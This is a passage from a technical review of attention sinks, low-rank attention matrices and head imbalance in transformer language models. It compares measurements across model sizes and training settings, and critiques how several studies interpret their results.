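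Most of the rise in the sink rate happens between 8B and 70B parameters. The 405B model is almost six times the size of the 70B model, but its sink rate is only 5 points higher.

These rates seem to be averages over prompts, since no whole number of heads out of 1,024 comes to 45.97 percent. Some heads probably pass the threshold on some prompts and miss it on others. A head below the threshold doesn't necessarily respond to the text, either. It might give the first token 75 percent of its attention weight, or always attend to the previous token.

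Barbero and colleagues also mapped the sink weight of every head and found the middle layers much more active than the other layers. In these models, first-token attention does not simply increase from the bottom layer to the top.

### Eighty percent of heads, or of attention

Barbero and colleagues report that 80 percent of the 405B model's heads form strong sinks, which is the sink rate in the table. They also report, as a separate measure, that almost 80 percent of the model's attention goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt.

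Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If 78.29 percent of heads give the BOS token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, the token receives between 63 and 96 percent of all attention. It receives 63 percent if those heads barely pass the threshold and the rest give it no attention, and 96 percent if those heads give it all their attention and the rest fall just short of the threshold. For the 8B model, the range is 37 to 89 percent. The ranges overlap, so the sink rates alone don't prove that the larger model gives the BOS token a greater share of its attention.

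A direct measurement of the share of attention on the first token suggests that model size has a smaller effect. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, ran eight texts of 128 tokens through three models. First-token attention averaged 55 percent in GPT-2 small, 64 percent in Pythia-410M and 68 percent in Llama-3-8B. The GPT-2 figure is close to the 57 percent that Vig and Belinkov found on Wikipedia sentences.

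If Llama 3.1 8B is similar to Llama-3-8B, the first token's share of attention rises by about 12 points between the 8B and 405B models, while the sink rate rises by 32 points. The sink rate can exaggerate a small shift in attention when many heads are close to its threshold. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different.

### A lower threshold and shorter texts

Gu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in five families: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. They found attention sinks even in Pythia-14M, but larger models tended to have stronger sinks only in Pythia. In LLaMA2, the sink rate was 92.47 percent at 7B and 91.69 percent at 13B. LLaMA3-8B reached 99.02 percent, more than twice the rate that Barbero and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B.

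The threshold could account for much of this disagreement. Gu and colleagues counted heads whose average attention to the first token was above 0.3. Nearly all heads in an 8B Llama model already exceed that level, so larger models can barely score higher. If 99 percent of heads exceed 0.3 and 46 percent exceed 0.8, about half lie in between. Those heads could attend much more strongly to the first token in a larger model without changing the count at 0.3.

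First-token attention also depends on text length, and Gu and colleagues used only 64 tokens. Suppose a head always scores the first token 5 higher than every other token and scores the others equally. Its average weight on the first token is 0.83 over a text of 64 tokens but 0.30 over 1,000 tokens, so it would pass a threshold of 0.8 on the short text and only just pass 0.3 on the long one.

Real models also have fewer heads with strong first-token attention when the text is longer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a few heads in Qwen2.5-7B had average first-token attention above 0.8 on web texts of varying length, but essentially none did on MMLU prompts of about 3,000 tokens. They also gave OLMo-2 7B Instruct three texts, adding one token at a time, and the number of heads with strong first-token attention fell as each text grew.

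The two studies also use different prompts and different models, Llama 3 and the later Llama 3.1. But prompts and settings can produce a gap of this size even within one model. Peng and colleagues measured a sink rate of 93.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B itself.

A ceiling doesn't explain the lack of a trend in every family. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has a sink rate of 77 percent at the low threshold, so the rate had room to rise with size. The GPT-2 models also range from 12 to 48 layers, so their sink rates should rise with depth if deeper models need stronger sinks to prevent over-mixing.

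A better comparison would use the same texts, cut to the same length, for every model in a family and report the percentage of heads above each possible threshold. This would show whether sinks strengthen at every threshold or only near one.

### Larger models use their heads less evenly

Fu and colleagues looked for a size effect in more model families, using 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions. They scored each head by its average implicit gate, which is one minus its average sink weight, so a low score means a strong sink. The models included Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B, and Qwen models from 0.5B to 72B. They report that in all three families, larger models have a greater contrast between a few active heads and many nearly inactive ones.

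They also define a measure of this contrast. For each layer, it divides the standard deviation of the heads' scores by their mean, and then averages the result over the $N_L$ layers:

$$\text{head imbalance} = \frac{1}{N_L}\sum_{l=1}^{N_L} \frac{\text{std}_h\left(\text{Imp}^{l,h}\right)}{\text{mean}_h\left(\text{Imp}^{l,h}\right)}$$

Here $\text{Imp}^{l,h}$ is the average gate of head $h$ in layer $l$. Fu and colleagues compare released models using heat maps instead of this number. The maps show a trend, but readers can't tell how large it is or whether it is steady.

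The imbalance also depends on both the differences between gates and their mean. Suppose half the heads in a layer have a gate of 0.5 and half have 0.3, giving an imbalance of 0.25. If every gate then falls by 0.2, the heads differ by as much as before, but the imbalance doubles to 0.5 because the mean has halved. A general strengthening of sinks can therefore look like growing inequality among heads.

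The prompts could also contribute to the trend. A large model may have more heads that specialise in material such as legal text or rare languages, and those heads would be inactive on arithmetic. However, in 2B-parameter models that Fu and colleagues trained, mostly the same heads in a layer were active on every dataset they tried, which counts against this explanation. It is uncertain whether a 70B model would behave the same way.

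### Little change in Qwen2.5 below 14B

Five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, provide the clearest evidence against a steady trend. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calculated their twelve scores for every head and compared each score's distribution between models. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a single threshold, this distance captures a shift anywhere in the distribution.

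On most scores, the distances between the four smaller models were close to zero. The 14B model differed from them on ten of the twelve scores, all except the average length of the value vectors and its layer-adjusted version. In first-token weight, the 14B model was closer to Llama models than to its own family.

Part of the apparent jump in first-token attention between 7B and 14B may come from a change in the sink's position. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, while Qwen2.5-14B uses the first. Moving the sink from position 1 to position 0 would greatly increase first-token attention without making any head less active. The move can't easily explain the differences in scores that ignore position, such as row entropy and output norm, so something else probably changed too.

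The 14B model has nearly twice as many parameters as the 7B model, with 48 layers instead of 28 and 1,920 heads instead of 784. Alibaba has not published how many tokens it used to train each size. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say their conclusion assumes the models differ only in size, but the amount of training data could also have differed.

Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B also had similar distributions, but this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size because Meta made the smaller model by pruning the larger one and training the result to imitate it.

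### Additional sinks in the middle layers

Some larger models develop attention sinks outside position 0, so measuring attention to that position alone misses them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "secondary sinks", tokens that look ordinary in the lower layers and become sinks partway through the network. They are usually newlines, spaces or digits, and they can occur anywhere in the text. They attract less attention than the BOS token and last for 2 to 22 layers.

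The feed-forward network in a particular layer makes some tokens other than the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token attract a lot of attention. In a 14B model that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-14B, this happens at layer 22, where the network turns the vectors of certain tokens towards the BOS token's vector and makes them much longer. The longer a token's new vector, the more attention the token receives and the more layers the effect lasts.

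Wong and colleagues counted secondary sinks by running 30 long solutions to competition mathematics problems through models from 11 families. They looked for tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's vector. The table shows their totals divided by 30.

| Model | Secondary sinks per solution | Layer where most begin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | 0 | – |
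| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,124 | 8 and 9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 11 and 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.9 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.4 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,195 | 11 |

The number of secondary sinks rises steeply with model size in Qwen3, but in Qwen2.5 it stays at one to three per solution from 7B upwards. Training on mathematics has a larger effect than size. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B has about 3,000 times as many secondary sinks as the ordinary version, though its rotary base is also 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in Llama-3.1-8B or in two sizes of CodeLlama.

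These sinks complicate comparisons based on the first token. In the DeepSeek model, the BOS token's share of attention is lowest in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear. Heads there may seem more active because some of their idle attention has moved to a newline. Llama 3.1 8B has no secondary sinks, so they can't explain its active middle layers. Wong and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1 70B or 405B. Qwen3-32B has more than a thousand secondary sinks per solution, so a first-token sink rate could substantially understate its idle attention.

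### Which kinds of heads become more common

Xu compared classes of heads in three smaller models: a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. The comparison covers only the heads whose outputs varied most between texts over the course of training. Xu assigned each head to the pattern it matched best.

| | GPT-2 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 30 of 144 | 30 of 144 | 80 of 384 |
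| Previous token | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Current token | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| First token | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Another class | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear class | 2 | 2 | 15 |

Previous-token heads make up about 30 percent of the heads examined in every model. The share of current-token heads falls from 47 to 23 percent, while the share of first-token heads rises from zero to 25 percent. Most of that rise occurs between GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which were trained on different data. Between the two Pythia models, the share increases only from 20 to 25 percent.

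The table also leaves out most first-token heads, because a head that keeps attending to the same token usually has an output that hardly varies. Xu classified at least 70 percent of Pythia 410M's 384 heads, or about 270, as first-token heads, but only 20 of these are among the 80 heads examined.

Xu concludes that the share of heads doing identifiable specialised work stays at 17 to 19 percent as models grow. This result was almost inevitable, because Xu examined only 20.8 percent of the heads in each model and could classify between 81 and 93 percent of those. Xu also describes the range of model sizes as eightfold, but 124 million to 410 million parameters is only a 3.3-fold increase.

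Two other calculations provide some independent support. In all three models, the ranking bends at 16 to 21 percent of heads, after which heads vary much less. The share of heads whose attention to the induction target exceeds a random baseline is 18.1 percent in Pythia 160M and 18.5 percent in Pythia 410M, but 25.8 percent in Pythia 1B and 4.7 percent in OLMo 1B. Xu accepts that the constant share does not hold across model families.

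The fall from five induction heads to one is also misleading, because it counts only the most variable heads. When Xu screened every head, Pythia 410M had 11 strong induction heads and the GPT-2 model had 6. The strongest head was less selective in Pythia, the larger model, so induction seems to be spread over more heads there. Three models with about a billion active parameters had only three or four strong induction heads each. The number of strong induction heads varies between models but does not grow in proportion to the total number of heads.

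### Attention patterns applied repeatedly

Li compared GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B using a measure based on the whole attention matrix. Repeated attention eventually makes all tokens alike, but the differences between them may persist or even grow for a while first. The measure shows how much temporary growth an attention pattern allows.

To calculate it, Li subtracts the matrix $P$, in which every token puts all its weight on the first, and applies a quantity called the Kreiss constant to what remains:

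$$K_{\text{dev}} = \sup_{|z|>1}\, (|z|-1)\,\big\lVert (zI - (A-P))^{-1} \big\rVert_2$$

Here $z$ ranges over the complex numbers outside the unit circle. The result is a lower bound on the largest amplification that any number of repetitions can produce. Its minimum value is 1, which the strongest sink heads in GPT-2 reach. Li subtracts $P$ because the mask otherwise determines the result, and every 128-token matrix in the study scored $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, whatever the model had learned.

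Each head also needs a baseline, so Li shuffled the attention weights in each row among the positions its token can attend to. This keeps the attention equally concentrated but randomizes which positions receive which weights.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Significantly below the shuffled baseline | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
| Significantly above it | 12 | 38 | 2 |
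| Median score as a share of the baseline (%) | 34 | 31 | 22 |

Most heads in all three models therefore suppress differences more than equally concentrated random attention would. The proportion of such heads is about 86 percent in Pythia-410M, no higher than in GPT-2, but 99.7 percent in Llama-3-8B. The heads that stay closest to the baseline or exceed it tend to be previous-token heads.

The three models come from different families, and the larger ones were trained with longer contexts (1,024 tokens for GPT-2, 2,048 for Pythia and 8,192 for Llama 3). They also use different normalisation and position encodings. Li's comparison within the Pythia family is less affected by such differences. After both models had trained on 300 billion tokens, the median score was 65 percent of the baseline in the 160M model and 31 percent in the 410M model.

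This evidence partly overlaps with the sink rate. A strong first-token sink automatically gives a low score, because a pattern close to $P$ leaves almost nothing after the subtraction. The measure also shows that the larger Pythia model damps differences between tokens more strongly, as the over-mixing argument predicts.

### Parameters, layers and heads

The numbers of parameters, layers and heads usually increase together, but a few pairs of models separate them better than others. The figures come from Barbero and colleagues, Li and Xu.

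| Comparison | Increase in parameters | Heads | Change in first-token measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | about 50 times | 1,024 to 16,128 | sink rate rises from 46 to 78% |
| Pythia, 160M to 410M | 2.6 times | 144 to 384 | damping score falls from 65 to 31% of baseline (stronger damping) |
| Pythia, 410M to 1B | 2.4 times | 384 to 128 | first-token class falls from at least 70 to 54% of heads |
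| OLMo 1B to OLMoE 1B-7B | 7 times | 256 to 256 | first-token class goes from 78% of heads to between 70 and 78% |

In all four cases, first-token attention follows the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia 1B is the most informative case because it has more than twice the parameters of Pythia 410M but a third as many heads, in 16 layers instead of 24. A smaller share of its heads are first-token heads, whereas the share should have risen if parameter count were the cause.

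Pythia 1B has both fewer layers and fewer heads, so it does not show whether depth or head count is responsible. Its heads are also four times as wide, and a wider head might respond to more kinds of text and so put its weight on the first token less often. The measures in the table differ too, and Xu's first-token class requires only about a tenth of a head's weight at one query position. These four comparisons can suggest that parameter count is not the cause, but they can't identify the actual cause.

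Depth alone could produce a rise in sink rate as large as the one in Llama 3.1. In the 8B model, the heads below the threshold are enough to fill about 17 of its 32 layers. If every model in the family had 17 layers' worth of these heads, the sink rate would be 78 percent in the 70B model and 86 percent in the 405B model. The measured rates are lower, at 73 and 78 percent. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model tested, and two layers are a smaller share of a deeper network.

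Shared keys could also raise the sink rate in larger Llama models. Four times as many heads share each key in the 405B model as in the 8B model, so a first-token key that easily attracts attention could affect more heads.

Training also differs between sizes. The 405B model saw far fewer tokens per parameter than the 8B model. Longer training tends to strengthen the effect in at least one family, as the damping that Li measured in Pythia-410M was still deepening at 300 billion tokens. The larger Llama 3.1 models also used lower learning rates, which tend to weaken sinks and so probably work against the trend.

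Instruction tuning matters less. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rates of the base and chat versions differed by less than one percentage point in three Llama models, but in Mistral-7B the rate fell from 97.5 to 88.3 percent after tuning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that score distributions in OLMo-2 7B barely changed across three stages of fine-tuning.

### Mixture-of-experts models

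Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, in which the experts are alternative feed-forward networks. Adding experts raises the parameter count without adding attention heads. OLMoE 1B-7B, for example, has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time, and it has as many heads as the ordinary OLMo 1B. Its share of first-token heads is no higher than OLMo 1B's, as expected if attention patterns depend on the attention layers and not on total size.

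Fu and colleagues' heat maps include larger models of this kind, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. They report that heads are used less evenly in GPT-OSS-120B than in GPT-OSS-20B. They measured this by the weight on the learned term that GPT-OSS models use as a built-in sink, so the result is evidence that larger models leave more heads idle, but not that they attend more to the first token.

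DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, also has a built-in sink. Fu and colleagues observe that the first token can still attract substantial attention in this model, but they do not report how much. In such a model, the idle share of a head's attention includes at least the weights on the built-in sink and the first token, so measuring only one of them would make the head look more active than it is.

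## Low-rank attention matrices in deep layers

If every token attends almost entirely to the same position, the rows of the attention matrix are nearly identical and the matrix is close to rank one. Sanyal and colleagues looked for such matrices in GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. They defined a matrix's approximate rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90 percent of its squared Frobenius norm. They averaged this rank for each head over texts of 100 tokens, then used the highest average in each layer as the layer's score.

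| | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XLarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 million | 770 million | 1.5 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Heads per layer | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| Rank-one layers in the upper half | 3 of 12 | no count given | 22 of 24 |
| Training tokens | 39 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 111 | 17 | 8.5 |

A rank can't be lower than one, so a layer scores exactly one only if every head has rank one on every sequence. In XLarge, 22 layers, each with 25 heads, meet this condition or come very close. The result hardly changed when Sanyal and colleagues moved the 90 percent cutoff to 80, 85 or 95 percent, or when they used a different text collection.

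The last two rows, calculated from the published batch sizes, make the model sizes harder to compare. XLarge has twice as many layers as Medium but was trained on a third as many tokens, so its low ranks could come from its depth or its shorter training.

### Half the heads in Llama 3

Newer models also have many near-rank-one heads, but these are distributed differently across layers. Sanyal and colleagues found that about 50 percent of heads were near rank one in Llama 3 8B and its 3B relative, 58 percent in OLMo 1B and Cerebras-GPT 2.7B, and 75 percent in Falcon-7B. They add that Llama 3 8B may have no layer in which all heads have collapsed to near rank one.

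The effect is roughly as strong in Llama 3 8B as in GPT-2 when measured by number of heads. The 22 collapsed layers of GPT-2 XLarge contain 46 percent of its heads, and some heads in its other layers are probably also near rank one. In Llama 3 8B, most layers seem to have at least one head of higher rank, which is enough to give the layer a high score.

The five models show no clear trend with size, since the 1B OLMo model has a larger share of near-rank-one heads than Llama 3 8B. A second measure, the number of columns that hold 90 percent of a matrix's squared size, does suggest a trend. In OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, this number was lower in the larger models, and for many heads in the 13B model it was one. All three had trained on a trillion tokens, so here too the larger models saw less text per parameter.

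### What a rank of one allows

Under a causal mask, an attention matrix has a rank of exactly one only if every token puts all its attention on the first token. Sanyal and colleagues describe their deep layers as performing "near-uniform averaging across the sequence", but heads that spread their attention evenly would not produce the ranks the paper reports.

With even attention, row $i$ contains $i$ entries of $1/i$, so its squared size is $1/i$. For 100 tokens, the total is

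$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 5.19$$

The largest singular value is the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. Multiplying a vector $u$ by this matrix replaces each entry $u_i$ with $m_i$, the average of all the entries up to that point. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, use Hardy's inequality to limit the length of the result:

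$$m_1^2 + m_2^2 + \dots + m_{100}^2 \;\le\; 4\,\left(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_{100}^2\right)$$

The largest singular value is therefore at most 2, so its square is at most 4, which is 77 percent of 5.19 and short of the required 90 percent. The actual figure for 100 tokens is about 51 percent, and it takes five singular values to reach 90 percent.

An attention matrix can have an approximate rank of one even when some of the attention goes to tokens other than the first. The table compares several attention patterns over 100 tokens.

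| Pattern | Share of squared size in the largest singular value | Approximate rank | Columns holding 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the first token | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Even spread, with causal mask | 51% | 5 | 30 |
| Even spread, without mask | 100% | 1 | 90 |
| 35% on the first token, the rest spread evenly | at least 91% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% on the first token, 25% on a different token in each row | at least 90% | 1 | 1 |

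The third row matters because Sanyal and colleagues omit the causal mask from both their formula for the attention matrix and their published attention maps. If they also calculated the ranks without the mask, evenly spread attention would have rank one. But it would then need 90 columns, whereas the deep layers of their GPT-2 models average close to one column. With or without the mask, their single-column result fits a sink much better than even averaging.

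The fourth row may explain the phrase. Sanyal and colleagues report that in the collapsed heads, all tokens except the sink receive nearly equal attention. A head could spread almost two thirds of its weight this way and still have an approximate rank of one, because the squares of many small weights add up to very little.

The last row is a greater problem for the idea that these heads no longer respond to the text. In that pattern, every token gives a quarter of its attention to a token that could be selected entirely by content. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, this quarter supplies nearly all of the head's output. Even with a cutoff of 95 percent instead of 90, such a head could give 18 percent of its attention to tokens selected by content.

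Li and Yao measured GPT-2 small on longer texts, with the causal mask in place. They used the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Over 1,024 tokens, the median across heads was 1.18, so the largest squared singular value typically made up about 85 percent of the sum. Attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would have a stable rank of at least 1.88 at the same length. A measure based on the unsquared singular values gave a median of 314 for the same heads. The heads' attention matrices have one dominant pattern and many weak ones, and whether they count as low-rank depends on how much weight the measure gives to the weak patterns.

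### Attention can collapse while tokens stay distinct

Sanyal and colleagues present their finding as an extension of the rank collapse theorem by Dong and colleagues, and describe that theorem as a result about attention matrices. The theorem is actually about the token vectors. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) states it as a limit on how far those vectors lie from their mean.

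The difference is large in a model with a residual stream. If every token attends only to the first, the head adds the same vector $v_0$ to each one:

$$x_i' = x_i + v_0, \qquad x_i' - x_j' = x_i - x_j$$

The differences between tokens do not change, even though the attention matrix has the lowest possible rank. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and concludes that a low-rank update is not evidence that representations are collapsing.

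The length of $v_0$ still matters, because a long shared vector makes tokens point in similar directions. If two token vectors of length 1 are at right angles, adding to each the same vector of length 3, at right angles to both, raises their cosine from 0 to 0.90. A vector of length 0.1 raises it only to 0.01. Since the sink's value vector is usually short, a rank-one head should leave tokens distinct in both distance and direction.

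In a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as an ordinary token's. Others, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, so their heads added a substantial shared vector to every token. Setting the value of a short-valued sink to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value changed them considerably. Removing the contribution of sinks with normal-length values did affect the result.

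Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink in a deep layer can collect information about the whole image and pass it on. A language model's first-token sink can only pass on information about the first token and its position, though a sink later in the text could carry more.

Token vectors can also become more alike when the attention matrices have high rank. *Mind the Gap* (2024) set every attention matrix in an untrained network to the identity, so that each token attended only to itself. The identity has the highest possible rank, but the token vectors still became more alike with depth, because repeated multiplication by weight matrices pushed them towards a few shared directions. In *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026), a different way of normalising attention slowed the loss of rank in products of attention matrices, but in some of the networks it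 barely changed how similar the token vectors became.

In trained Llama models, the two kinds of collapse also occur at different depths. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the token vectors in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and found a steep drop in layers 1 to 3, where the massive activations appear. Much of this drop may come from a single token. Based on the values Sun and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, the first token would account for 99.8 percent of the total squared length of the vectors in a 100-token text. The matrix of token vectors would then be almost rank one, even if the other 99 tokens differed greatly.

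*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) reports that models usually crashed during training when their attention became both concentrated and low-rank, but not when each token attended mainly to itself. Low rank alone does not cause a crash, since GPT-2 XLarge finished training with 22 near-rank-one layers and predicted text better than the smaller models.

### Starting a new model from old layers

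To test whether collapsed layers had learned anything useful, Sanyal and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 small for 100,000 steps. They copied four of its layers into a new four-layer model and trained that model for another 100,000 steps. The table shows the new model's final loss for each set of copied layers, with layers numbered from 1.

| Layers copied | Average of the layers' ranks | Final loss |
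|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | – | 3.25 |
| 1 to 4 | 8.40 | 3.22 |
| 5 to 8 | 9.48 | 3.19 |
| 9 to 12 | 1.22 | 3.23 |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the last four layers were about as useful as a random start and contain little transferable knowledge, but their results are less clear. Only layers 5 to 8 stand out. Layers 9 to 12 beat the random start by 0.02 and fell short of layers 1 to 4 by only 0.01, and without error ranges we can't tell whether such gaps are meaningful.

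Copying a layer also transfers its feed-forward network, so the test doesn't isolate attention. In a 16-layer version of GPT-2 Medium, copying the attention weights from a trained model lowered the loss from 2.86 to 2.84, and copying the feed-forward weights lowered it to 2.85. Copying both lowered it to 2.80. Most of the benefit required copying both parts together, and the rank of an attention matrix can't measure that combined effect.

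The gaps were wider in larger models. Sanyal and colleagues initialized a 12-layer Medium and an 18-layer Large with the deep layers of the full models and trained them for 10,000 steps. Both did about as well as randomly initialized models and much worse than models initialized with the early layers. In another test, they copied layers 16 to 24 of Medium into a new 24-layer model and initialized the rest randomly. This model did worse than one initialized entirely at random.

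Rank probably doesn't explain these results. In the Medium model with published ranks, only 3 of the last 12 layers had rank one, so most of the layers copied from Medium were probably not collapsed. Deep layers may transfer badly because they were trained on input that earlier layers had already processed. But layers 5 to 8 of GPT-2 small were also moved away from their usual input, and they transferred best.

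Sanyal and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a collapsed head might be a poor starting point. Suppose every token gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the sink. They prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} \right\rVert \le 2\epsilon \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i} \right\rVert$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $s_i$ contains token $i$'s attention scores, and $a_i$ contains the resulting weights. With 95 percent of the attention on the sink, at most a tenth of the gradient gets through to the scores. The query and key matrices then change slowly, and the head may stay collapsed.

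This argument applies only if the head rests at every token. If the head attends to something else at a particular word, it can still learn from texts containing that word. The bound also doesn't cover the value and output matrices, which get their gradients through a different path.

### Inheritune

Sanyal and colleagues built a training recipe called Inheritune on these findings. It copies the embeddings, the first half of the layers and the output layer from a trained model, then trains the shorter model. If the loss is still higher than the original model's, the recipe adds two more layers and trains again. The table shows the final losses.

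| | Medium | Large | XLarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, full and short model | 24 and 16 | 36 and 18 | 48 and 24 |
| Full model, 100,000 steps | 2.81 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Short model, random start, 100,000 steps | 2.86 | 2.97 | 2.69 |
| Short model, random start, 200,000 steps | 2.83 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Short model, Inheritune, 100,000 steps | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.64 |

The 24-layer model trained with Inheritune matched the 48-layer XLarge model and averaged slightly higher accuracy across seven question sets, at 55.5 percent compared with 53.9. Its largest gain was in predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 43.3 percent compared with 39.9 for the XLarge model.

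The copied layers had already trained for 100,000 steps in the original model, so the fairest comparison is with a short model trained for 200,000 steps. At the XLarge size, that model reached a loss of 2.62, lower than Inheritune's. An ordinary 24-layer model can therefore match the 48-layer one with longer training and no inherited layers. Inheritune still did better at the other two sizes, though the Medium version took three rounds of training.

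Sanyal and colleagues credit the recipe's success to fewer collapsed layers. In XLarge, 22 of the 24 layers in the upper half of the original model were rank-one, compared with 2 of 12 in the Inheritune model. But the loss fell by only 0.01. Collapsed layers may waste parameters and computation, but removing nearly all of them hardly improved prediction. The rank comparison is also between a short model and a full-depth one, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of having fewer layers.

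### Models trained on far more data

The GPT-2 results could reflect too little training. Large has twice as many parameters as Medium but was trained on a third as many tokens, and it ended with a higher loss. XLarge was trained on 8.5 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B and 1,900 for Llama 3.1 8B. With so little text, a 48-layer model may not have learned to use the upper half of its layers, and a 24-layer model could easily match it.

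More data does not seem to remove low-rank heads. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text as GPT-2 XLarge, yet about half its heads are near rank one. In the models that Fu and colleagues tracked, the contrast between active and nearly inactive heads grew during training. Longer training may still prevent whole layers from collapsing. That would fit the difference between GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, but these models also differ in position encoding, shared keys and normalisation.

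Sanyal and colleagues ran their transfer tests and Inheritune only on GPT-2 models, so the finding that half the layers can be removed without raising the loss may not extend to Llama. Studies that remove attention layers have found redundancy in other models. He et al. (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, attribute it to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that are already too similar, and small attention outputs. Only the first is a property of the attention matrix, so the rank of a layer's attention matrices is at best a partial guide to whether a model needs that layer. In Llama 3 8B, low-rank and higher-rank heads share the same layers, so removing a whole layer would usually remove some of both.

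## Training experiments that make the patterns appear or disappear

Released models usually differ in depth, training data, learning rate and head count all at once, so comparing them rarely shows which difference causes a pattern. Researchers can separate these factors by training the same model repeatedly and changing one setting each time. Most of these experiments report only one run per setting, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

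### How a small model develops a sink

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, 10 layers and 8 heads per layer. The standard run took 20,000 steps and used 5 billion tokens of text. Attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 then rose to 18.2 percent.

A lower learning rate delays sinks and weakens them, even when extra steps make up for the slower learning.

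| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4 | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.2 | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11.2 | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8 | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2.9 | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3 | 3.67 |

The model in the last row predicted text best, but its sink rate was a fifth of the highest in the table, so strong sinks are not simply a sign of a well-trained model.

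Weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step, strengthens sinks up to a point. The sink rate was 15 percent without it, 18 percent at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41 percent at 0.5, where the loss was slightly worse. At 2.0 the model learned poorly and the rate fell to 6 percent.

Gu and colleagues also trained models on less text for the same number of steps, so the same text was repeated many times. With only 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1 percent. They attribute this to the shortage of data and not to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text. But both models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, just when sinks normally appear, so the experiment can't clearly separate the two causes.

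The choice of first token also affects the sink. Replacing it with a random token in every training sequence raised the sink rate to 27 percent, and using the same token every time raised it to 74 percent. When the fixed token came second or third, the sink moved to that position. These replacements may raise the sink rate because a sink token loses most of the information about its own identity, and a random or fixed token has little useful information to lose. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

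Position encoding had less influence. Attention sinks formed with every type tested, and even in a model with no position encoding, which had a sink rate of 20 percent. This fits the view that the causal mask is enough to distinguish the first token.

### Context length

Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on sequences of 128 to 2,048 tokens, using 5 billion tokens in total for each model. Almost no attention sinks formed at length 128, and many more formed at the longer lengths, although all the models reached similar losses. Gu and colleagues likewise found that sinks don't form when each token can attend only to a small window of recent tokens. Sinks seem to be of little use when a head has few tokens to ignore.

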